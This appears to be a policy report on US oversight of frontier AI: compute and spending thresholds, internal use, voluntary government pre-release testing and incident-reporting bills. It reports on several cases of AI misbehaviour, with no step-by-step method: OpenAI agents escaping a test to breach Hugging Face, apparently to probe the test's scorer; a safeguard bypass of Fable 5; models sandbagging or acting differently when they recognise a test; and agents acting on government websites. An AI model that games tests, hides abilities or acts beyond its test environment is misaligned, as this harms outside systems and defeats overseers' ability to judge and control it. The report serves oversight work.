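| Large | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Very large | 2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Reaching the threshold is also expensive. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Then 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour. Nobody spends that much by accident, and few universities or start-ups could afford it. By contrast, testing every new model for dangerous abilities would take experts a lot of time, most of it spent on harmless models.

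This filter worked well for some years because officials could guess where the most capable models would come from. Caputo explains that adding computation and data improved models in a roughly predictable way, and that the necessary chips were scarce. Officials could therefore watch a handful of companies and leave everyone else alone.

### Why the filter has weakened

Developers now also improve models by rewarding them for good answers, called reinforcement learning, and by letting them work longer on each question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, used both methods. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) concluded that o1-mini almost certainly fell outside SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that also used the 10²⁶ threshold.

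Reinforcement learning is part of training, so a law can count the computation it uses, but whether it does depends on the wording. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry observers who put all the work after a model's initial training at 10 to 20% of the total computation. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the initial training, and the later stages make up 20% of the total. The total is 1.125 × 10²⁶, so the model passes the 10²⁶ threshold only if the law adds the stages together. The 2024 proposal defined both the initial and later stages as training, but it applied to any single "training run" above the threshold. A company could perhaps have argued that two separate runs, each below 10²⁶, did not count as one run above it.

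When a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, it is unclear which model's total should include that computation. Training runs also fail and restart from an earlier point, so a regulator has to decide whether to count the lost computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies could exploit these ambiguities to stay just below the threshold, and that officials might then have to audit the calculations without making anyone safer.

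The training total excludes the computation used to run a model after training. Producing one token takes roughly 2 × N operations for a model with N parameters. If the model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers instead of 1,000, the answer takes about 100 times as much computation and may be much better, but the developer's report would not change.

A compute threshold is still useful because it can pick out the largest models with almost no effort. Caputo thought the end of the old pattern was likely but not certain, and he was writing in early 2025, when labs were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs. Ball later attributed Mythos's abilities to its size and training, which suggests that scale still matters a good deal. But officials should not assume that every model below the threshold is harmless.

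### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The amount is illustrative. They argue mainly that a spending trigger would need fewer updates than a technical one, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology. They compare AI developers with banks and insurers, which American law often regulates as whole companies because the products change quickly.

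A company-based duty could also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as a developer failing to protect a valuable training method from spies or hiring an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Officials would not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, which is difficult because developers constantly modify and combine their systems. The company would instead report regularly on the abilities it had found and the tests it had run, and would separately report any major decision likely to increase its models' abilities or the risk of severe harm.

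Ball and Ramakrishnan also considered tying the duty directly to dangerous abilities. They rejected this for now, partly because a company could then avoid regulation by not looking for such abilities.

The obvious way to evade a spending trigger is to split the work among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this as they do in banking and labor law, and with so few frontier developers the trick would be hard to hide. They admit to having no good answer to a more serious problem, which is what to do if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers. Some hypothetical cases show what each trigger would miss:

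| Hypothetical case | Over 10²⁶ operations? | Over $1 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|
| A large company's new flagship model | Yes | Yes |
| A large company's small reasoning model | No | Yes |
| A start-up that spends $400 million, mostly on one large run | Yes | No |
| A low-cost developer matching last year's best model | No | No |

For tracking, requiring reports from any company that meets either condition seems best. This would add few companies and cover everything in the table except the low-cost developer, which officials would have to find by testing released products and watching published research.

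### Models that only the developer uses

Many rules for frontier AI apply when a company releases a model. The FRONTIER Act's public reports would be due by release, and under the June 2026 order the government asks for access shortly before release. Such rules can leave the government uninformed while a company uses a powerful model internally, even though the company may already be using that model to help build its successor.

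Suppose a developer trains a large model from June to August, begins using it internally in September and releases it in December. Under the 2024 proposal, the developer's 15 April notice would have had to cover everything planned until 15 October, so the bureau would have known about the model before training began. If officials instead got access 30 days before release, they would first see the model in November, after two months of internal use.

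The bureau could not have learned from the April notice how dangerous the model was, because the model would not yet have existed. The bureau would have had to ask again once the company had tested it. Early notice is mainly useful because officials then know when to ask and have time to find suitable experts.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe several ways internal use can go wrong. A model with goals its developer did not intend could help build later models or monitor the company's own security, so one failure could spread to many systems. Two fairly safe models could also be dangerous together, for example if one were a skilled autonomous agent and the other knew how to create a biological threat. An unreleased model can already harm people outside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

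But internal use exposes fewer people than public release, and a company can usually shut down its own copy quickly. Researchers may also try many versions of a model in a week, and a separate report on each would overwhelm officials. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to regularly summarize how it uses its strongest internal models, and to notify the government promptly when it gives one substantial new powers, such as control over the company's security systems.

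### What developers should report, and to whom

The fullest proposal for such reports comes from Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Some of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal partly reflects what a large developer might accept. They would give each audience different information:

| Information | Examples | Recipients |
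|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, computation, data, training goals, how people use the model | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, dangerous abilities, incidents | Government, other developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, staff screening, internal audits | Government, other developers, independent experts |

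Kolt and colleagues admit that these categories overlap. For example, a new method of making a model behave as intended is a safety measure but may also be a valuable trade secret. Their appendices give more detail for two fields, one of which is cybersecurity. There, a company would tell only the government where it trains its models and which known flaws exist in the software it uses. It would give the government, other developers and independent experts evidence that a model can write malware or copy itself.

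Other developers would receive information only if they contributed their own. Reports to them and to the outside experts could leave out the company's name, though readers might sometimes guess it from the tests described. Trusted agencies would get the full version, and a company could send its most dangerous findings to only some of them, such as a biosecurity agency.

The protection therefore depends heavily on the agencies. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs good information security, technical skill, the authority to respond, and independence. Independence may be the hardest to guarantee, given recent reports of White House involvement at CAISI.

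Companies might also avoid looking for problems they would have to report. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in the system, and penalizing those that carelessly or deliberately misreport. The protection should let a company report a dangerous ability without exposing itself to a lawsuit for doing so, but the company should still have to pay damages if it ignores the danger and someone is hurt. Minimum testing requirements would also help, but they would go beyond tracking and need more support in Congress.

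The whole system could be voluntary at first. Each company would pay a deposit and get it back gradually as it reported in good faith. That would suit a light-touch government, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could decline to join.

### What the states now require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it expressly counts later reinforcement learning toward the total. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and explain how they secure unreleased weights. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

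The law also partly covers the period before release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. The law requires much less than Kolt and colleagues propose, because the company largely decides how to assess the risk and the office receives only a summary.

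New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers. Illinois also has a frontier AI statute, which is another target of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause.

Federal officials can read whatever the companies publish, but the companies' confidential summaries about internal use go to California. The state may share incident reports with the federal government but does not have to. A formal agreement to share the summaries too might be the quickest improvement, if state law allows it and the federal agency can keep them secret.

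Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws does not mention California's statute, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025). The order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules, but that work later stalled. For now, California's emergency services office has a legal right to regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and no federal rule gives any agency the same right.

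## Government testing before release

A developer's report contains only what the company has found and decided to share. Officials who test the model themselves can check the company's claims and look for dangers it missed. In a federal test before release, the developer gives officials access to a model, and they test it and send back their findings. The developer then decides what to do about those findings. The company takes part voluntarily, and the testers cannot stop a release.

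### The agreements with developers

CAISI, then still called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The Trump administration kept them but renegotiated the terms to fit its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

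By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement did not name the models or give any results. The agreements also cover testing after release, so some of the 40 evaluations may have tested products already on sale.

Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none. Testers need to find out both what the model can do and how well the safeguards stop people from using those abilities. If they saw only the finished product, they could easily mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and anyone who gets around the safeguards or steals the weights could use that ability.

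The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes. Developers therefore get advice from people they could not hire, and can fix problems before customers find them. Besides good relations with the government, this is probably companies' main reason for joining.

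The arrangement is much weaker than federal safety testing of cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). CAISI cannot set binding standards, and AI developers, unlike carmakers, can avoid testing by declining to sign an agreement.

### Mythos and the administration's change of course

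Federal testing attracted little political attention until April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems and applications on its own. The company gave access to 50 organizations, which used the model to find and repair flaws in their software. When Anthropic planned to add another 70, the White House objected. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* attributes the objection to national security concerns and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

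It was unclear whether the White House had legal authority to limit the preview, and Anthropic had not said whether it would challenge the objection. The decision was also hard on security grounds. Giving more organizations access increases the risk that the model leaks, but it also lets more defenders repair their systems before attackers have a similar tool.

In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, held two meetings about Mythos and similar models, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups. The office was also discussing a plan to require the Pentagon to test any model deployed to federal, state or local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The plan was much narrower than the pre-release clearance that other press reports described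 that week. Even a hands-off administration could defend it, because a government that tests what it uses is acting as a careful customer.

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came a day after that report. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change from the earlier policy of fast innovation without guardrails. The policy did change, but CAISI had already been testing models for well over a year. Mythos probably did more to win political support for the testing than to start it.

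The White House had invited leading AI executives to the signing that Trump called off on 21 May. Tech Policy Press described the order he signed on 2 June as nearly identical to the postponed draft. If that draft was the 90-day version AI Central reported, the cut to 30 days was one of the few real concessions the delay produced.

### Section 3 of the June order

The testing provisions are in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out in full. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult several White House offices and NIST, CAISI's parent agency. A model would go through the process roughly as follows:

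1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess its cyber abilities with the classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
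4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The threshold covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it, though CAISI could still test the model under its own agreements.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. Suppose a company plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 December. The government could have access from 1 September, three months before the public. Testers could keep working through October and November if the company let them, but by then the partners could also leak or misuse the model.

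The choice of partners has commercial consequences too. A bank with early access can repair its systems before its competitors can, and a security company can build a product around the new model. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly judge who deserves to be one. She wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria based on what an organization does. This would take few resources and reveal nothing about the classified benchmark.

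Section 3 also disclaims mandatory licensing. A White House fact sheet published with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeats this and contrasts the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

The clause only keeps officials from citing section 3 as authority for a license. It doesn't forbid them to restrict a model under another law, and section 5 of the order preserves agencies' existing powers. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later were therefore consistent with the order's text. Around the same time, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. That request would have been hard to refuse, because OpenAI had just seen Anthropic take two products offline.

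Lawyers who advise developers noticed early that the framework might not be entirely voluntary in practice. The subtitle of Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary "with mandatory implications". Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight, and suggested that developers consider leaving room for a 30-day government review in their release schedules. If most of them do, the review could become normal practice without any law requiring it.

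### What followed the August deadline

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the framework was complete. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

On 4 August White House staff discussed the framework for testing AI models with industry. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only companies in the process would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Companies without an invitation knew no more than the public. Outsiders could not tell whether allied governments might qualify as trusted partners, and Britain and the European Union did not comment. The meetings also covered open models, and Nvidia, whose chief executive favors them, sent staff.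 The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. The list may be incomplete, so Musk's company could be taking part even though it isn't named. Companies that are taking part may not have submitted a model. Because the government has kept the process private, outsiders cannot check which models, if any, the NSA director has designated.

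CAISI also released less information. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. In August, members of Congress began asking about the silence.

Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark, but the order does not require it for the rest of the framework. The administration could now publish the deadlines, the criteria for partners and a company's rights during a review. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence should be explained "in the public eye".

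### What government testers have found

The clearest published warning about hacking is still the one from Britain's AI Security Institute about Mythos and GPT-5.5. Testers measure hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack without touching a real system. The model has to complete all of the attack's many steps, such as getting into one machine and then reaching a better protected one.

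A range can reveal a danger that separate puzzles would hide. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, the model succeeds at each with the same probability q, and a failure at any step ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is then q²⁰:

| Success at each step (hypothetical) | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

A gain of eight percentage points per step makes the full attack more than five times as likely to succeed. This may partly explain why a new model can seem suddenly dangerous even though scores on short tasks have risen only gradually. Real attacks are messier because a model may recover from a failed step, and a company's security staff may notice the intruder. A simulation without active defenders tends to overstate the danger to a well-guarded network, though perhaps not to a small hospital with nobody monitoring its network.

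CAISI's recent public work includes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with it. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as designing molecules and synthesizing compounds, where the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Experts chose the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

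The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was also differed significantly from the experts', and the models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

These results are more useful for improving safeguards than for estimating the risk of an attack. The researchers wanted to learn how much a model helps a novice, which they call uplift. Testers would have to give similar people the same task with and without the model to measure this directly. If 5% of novices succeeded using a search engine and 20% succeeded using the model, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. A model that is 67% accurate could provide almost no uplift if its answers were in any textbook, or a great deal if they were hard to find elsewhere.

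Anthropic's dispute with the government in June produced a test of safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Their report led to the export controls.

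Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several of them, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and all eight models tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. The comparison is a good test of whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, since they could already have used the other models. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the comparison covered only the examples in the report, not everything a more persistent attacker might have got out of the model.

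The administration, by contrast, accused the company of "recklessness". According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround that Amazon and five other companies found gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. That is a far more serious claim than the one Anthropic addressed.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the technique. The company reports that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block methods that nobody has found yet.

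### Who is best placed to test

Representative Gottheimer's argument that private testers lack security clearances is strongest where the right answer is secret. If a model describes how to build part of a nuclear weapon, someone without classified knowledge may not be able to tell whether the description would work. The tester's questions could also reveal what the government considers important, so testers need a secure setting even to ask them. In cybersecurity, the NSA may know of unpublished flaws and of methods that foreign spies are using.

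Officials can also judge how a discovery affects systems that outsiders cannot see. After the 3 December meeting on the accord, for example, the White House repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", Reuters reported. Cryptography protects military communications and bank transfers, and few private evaluators could assess both. Because outsiders cannot see some of these systems, they have little choice but to take much of the government's assessment on trust.

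But much of the work needs no clearance. Scale built DualChem with experts it chose itself, and Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass. Private researchers routinely look for flaws in ordinary software, where they can check an attack by trying it. So the government's advantage is probably greatest for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and smaller for hacking, although the NSA has considerable expertise in hacking. Section 3 of the June order covers hacking but leaves out the three kinds of weapons.

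The leading developers can limit private evaluators' access and stop using them. Government testers have much the same problem while testing is voluntary, but their income does not come from the companies. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has left if companies are also supposed to set up internal teams and hire outside evaluators. Private evaluators could reasonably handle routine checks, while officials test the few abilities that take classified knowledge to assess and repeat a sample of the private tests.

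Liu worries about government errors. The director of the NSA helps set the threshold and also decides which models pass it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as independent assessors. These centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do long-term technical work for the government. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorize cloud services for government use.

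Her proposal is one of the better ways to get both clearances and technical independence, though adding another assessor would take some time and money. It would do less to reduce political pressure. The centers depend on the Defense Department for their contracts, and the department has been in open conflict with one of the developers whose models they would assess. The centers could catch a badly designed benchmark but might hesitate to contradict a senior official in public.

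### Where the tests fall short

Thirty days is a short time to look for rare failures. Suppose an AI agent does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 day-long tasks, and testers can run ten tasks at a time. They would complete 300 tasks in 30 days and have about a 26% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If customers later ran a million such tasks, it would happen about 1,000 times. More computing power would help, and Anthropic has promised a significant amount for government testing, along with technical staff to work with the evaluators.

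Rare failures matter less when testers are measuring ability, since a few successful attacks can be enough to show that a model is dangerous. A negative result is harder to interpret because people often get better results from a model after release by giving it better tools or instructions, and the developer may also update it. A test before release therefore needs follow-up, and the CAISI agreements rightly allow for tests afterward. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear during the training and evaluation of frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

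If benchmark questions appear in the training data, a model may also answer them correctly without having the general ability they are meant to measure. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for this reason, with questions that no model has seen. The classified benchmark has an advantage here, but could lose it. The White House's fact sheet describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", and a developer that could use it freely might learn to score just below the threshold.

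A harder problem is that a model may recognize that it is being tested. It may behave more carefully than it would with a real customer, so testers would underestimate how often it misbehaves. It could also do badly on purpose, which would make a dangerous model look weak. Removing the safeguards does not fix either problem. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, read the full record of what the model did, and compare its behavior in tests and in ordinary use. The comparison requires the developer's logs, which a short period of access may not include.

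Realistic tests are risky because a capable model may do real damage if it escapes. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from inside a test. A government agency that runs hacking tests on models without safeguards needs at least as much isolation as the developer does. An escape from a federal laboratory would also make other companies much less willing to share their models.

Even an accurate test may have little effect, because neither the CAISI agreements nor section 3 lets officials block a release. The alternatives are awkward. The government used export controls to restrict Fable 5 three days after its release on 9 June, when customers were already using it. The controls were also poorly suited to the problem, because they applied only to foreign nationals, and an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

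Officials and developers could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance how to respond to a bad result. Anthropic notes that the industry has no common way to rate how serious a bypass is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. The company is drafting a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. A bypass that gives an attacker only what a weaker public model already provides would score low on capability, and officials would have little reason to shut a product down over it.

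Anthropic wants strong regulation to make such rules binding on every frontier developer. Until then, a company could rate a bypass in its own product as minor, and officials who disagreed would again have to rely on requests and export controls.

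## Reporting AI incidents to the government

Even good tests before release will miss some dangers, so officials also need to know what goes wrong during testing and after release. In 2026, AI agents caused trouble on several systems belonging to other organizations. No federal law specifically required AI developers to report such incidents to the government.

### What officials knew, and when

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the company found out only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public the next day, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

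The early accounts were also incomplete. In July, Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* described the models as hunting for benchmark answers. In August, METR found that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked, and that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. A useful reporting system would need to let companies send a short first report and correct it later.

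The other three incidents involved government websites. One affected Australia's Medicare portal in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until 10 September, at least ten weeks later. OpenAI's agents also probed US government sites over the summer, and the Associated Press reported the company's disclosure in late September.

Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete applications for temporary US visas through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, described the case as recently reported in October, but did not say when Anthropic found the applications or when officials learned of them. The applications probably did little damage, but other agencies with similar websites could have checked their sites for the same problem if they had known.

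### What counts as an incident

The simplest rule is to report harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, roughly follows this rule. Kolt and colleagues point out that it covers only tangible harm from AI systems already in use, so it leaves out vulnerabilities and near misses. They would have developers report near misses as well.

California's law, in force since January, also bases its reporting requirements largely on harm. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. But the law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face breach probably fell outside it.

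The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The fourth is actual harm on the scale the bill defines as catastrophic.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced a separate bill on 25 June, before the Hugging Face breach, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. That bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), goes further by also requiring developers to report certain dangerous abilities, such as the ability to substantially help someone build a biological weapon who could not otherwise do so. It would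 probably have required Anthropic to report Mythos's hacking abilities within a week of recognizing them.

Moran's bill has an explicit near-miss clause, which covers serious events that were reasonably likely to happen but were prevented by something other than the developer's safeguards, such as a user's lack of skill or luck. The clause excludes near misses that a safeguard stopped, although the developer would still have to report a model's attempt to evade human oversight. This exclusion sensibly limits the number of reports, but it loses some information about which safeguards work and how often models test them.

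| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Homeland Security | Commerce secretary | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Events during tests | Do not count | Count unless three conditions hold | Count, except some deception during tests designed to provoke it |
| Near misses | No separate clause | Count if only luck or outsiders prevented serious harm | No separate clause |
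| Use of a report against the company | No bar | Barred, with exceptions | No bar in the sponsors' summary |

### The bills and the Hugging Face breach

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the breach because it exempts "red-teaming or other structured testing", as Tom's Hardware also concluded. The House bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's live systems were not, so a government lawyer could argue that the red-teaming exemption did not apply. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was part of a test.

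Homeland Security could not easily close this gap by itself. The bill would let the department update by rule which companies and systems the law covers, but not what counts as an incident. Congress could fix the problem by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment. A developer could then provoke bad behavior in its own laboratory without reporting it, but would have to report any test that reached someone else's computers.

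Moran's other bill would very likely have applied to the breach, since it covers a model's attempts to gain unauthorized access to systems. It exempts behavior during a test only if the behavior came solely from a test designed to provoke it, the model is not in production use, and the behavior does not suggest the model would act similarly in real use. OpenAI's test did prompt its models to attack, as Broadband Breakfast reports, but it was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also apparently already in use outside OpenAI.

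The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered it as a loss of control, a category with no exception for tests. Incident reports under the bill would also cover whether internal use was involved, so the duty would apply to unreleased models. However, the text from the U.S. House of Representatives does not define "loss of control", so a company could claim it never lost control of a model that it could still switch off. A short definition covering any unauthorized action on an outside system would settle most such arguments.

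Representative Trahan's November outline would not change this result, because the revision Broadband Breakfast describes concerns which state laws remain in force. It could matter for later incidents, since states could then add duties that the federal law lacks, such as reporting near misses. Representative Lieu is drafting a bill on AI testing, audits and disclosure that would also set a federal floor.

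None of the three bills clearly covers the visa applications. Filling in a public form is not unauthorized access, and 20 incomplete applications are not a catastrophe. They might count as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, depending on what Anthropic had told its agents to do. Yet the administration has used this case to argue for mandatory reporting. A rule that covers it would need a lower threshold, perhaps any unintended action by an agent on a government system.

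The deadlines would also have made little difference in July. OpenAI knew of the incident on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 23 July under the FRONTIER Act, 27 July under Moran's bill and 4 August under the Kill Switch Act. It told the public before any of those dates. The more serious delay came before 20 July, when OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. All three deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring would have more time to report. Reporting rules would work better alongside a duty to keep logs and check them promptly.

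### Where a report should go

An agency that hears from victims could shorten the delay before a developer learns of an incident. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public submit incident reports too. Hugging Face could have sent one on 16 July, even without knowing whose agents were responsible, and the government could then have asked each developer to search its logs. But the under secretary would be required to review only the developers' reports, with review of the public's reports left optional. This is a weakness because a victim may notice an attack before the developer does.

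A developer should also tell the organization whose systems its model entered, usually before it tells the government, so that the victim can repair its systems and preserve evidence. None of the three incident clauses requires this, though the FRONTIER Act would require a report to law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident threatened someone's life or safety. After the victim has been told, the government can warn others who use the same software.

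Whichever agency receives incident reports has to be able to understand them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an online commentary, predicts that the new office would be unprepared and underpowered. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the June draft of the bill would have sent reports to CAISI, which already works with the developers, although it gave developers 15 days to report. A new office would need time to build those relationships. The most practical arrangement may be one federal address for all reports, with CAISI helping to interpret them and CISA warning the owners of vulnerable networks.

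Few countries have solved these problems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. At most seven of them (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### How aviation collects near misses

In 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided hitting a mountain on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about it. About six weeks later, a TWA flight on the same approach hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

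The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975 and soon had NASA run it, because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses. NASA, which has no such power, removes names and other identifying details from reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System before sharing information from them. The FAA generally will not fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

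NASA has received more than two million reports, including around 100,000 a year recently. The FAA handles about 45,000 flights a day, so there is roughly one report for every 160 flights, although several people sometimes report the same event. Fatal accidents are far too rare to provide as much information about how flights go wrong. American flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, training and air traffic control also contributed, so no one can tell how much of the improvement came from the reports.

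This system's neutral recipient and its protection for honest mistakes suit AI best. Anonymity would be harder to copy because only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas aviation has hundreds of thousands of pilots. A report about an unusual agent might easily reveal which company wrote it. The government could still hide the company's name from the public, but other developers might guess it.

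Voluntary participation can also leave gaps. Railroads have a similar program, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System. A bill introduced in February would require Amtrak and the largest freight railroads to join, according to *House members introduce rail safety bill* (2026). An earlier Senate bill on AI incidents also took a voluntary approach, relying on NIST.

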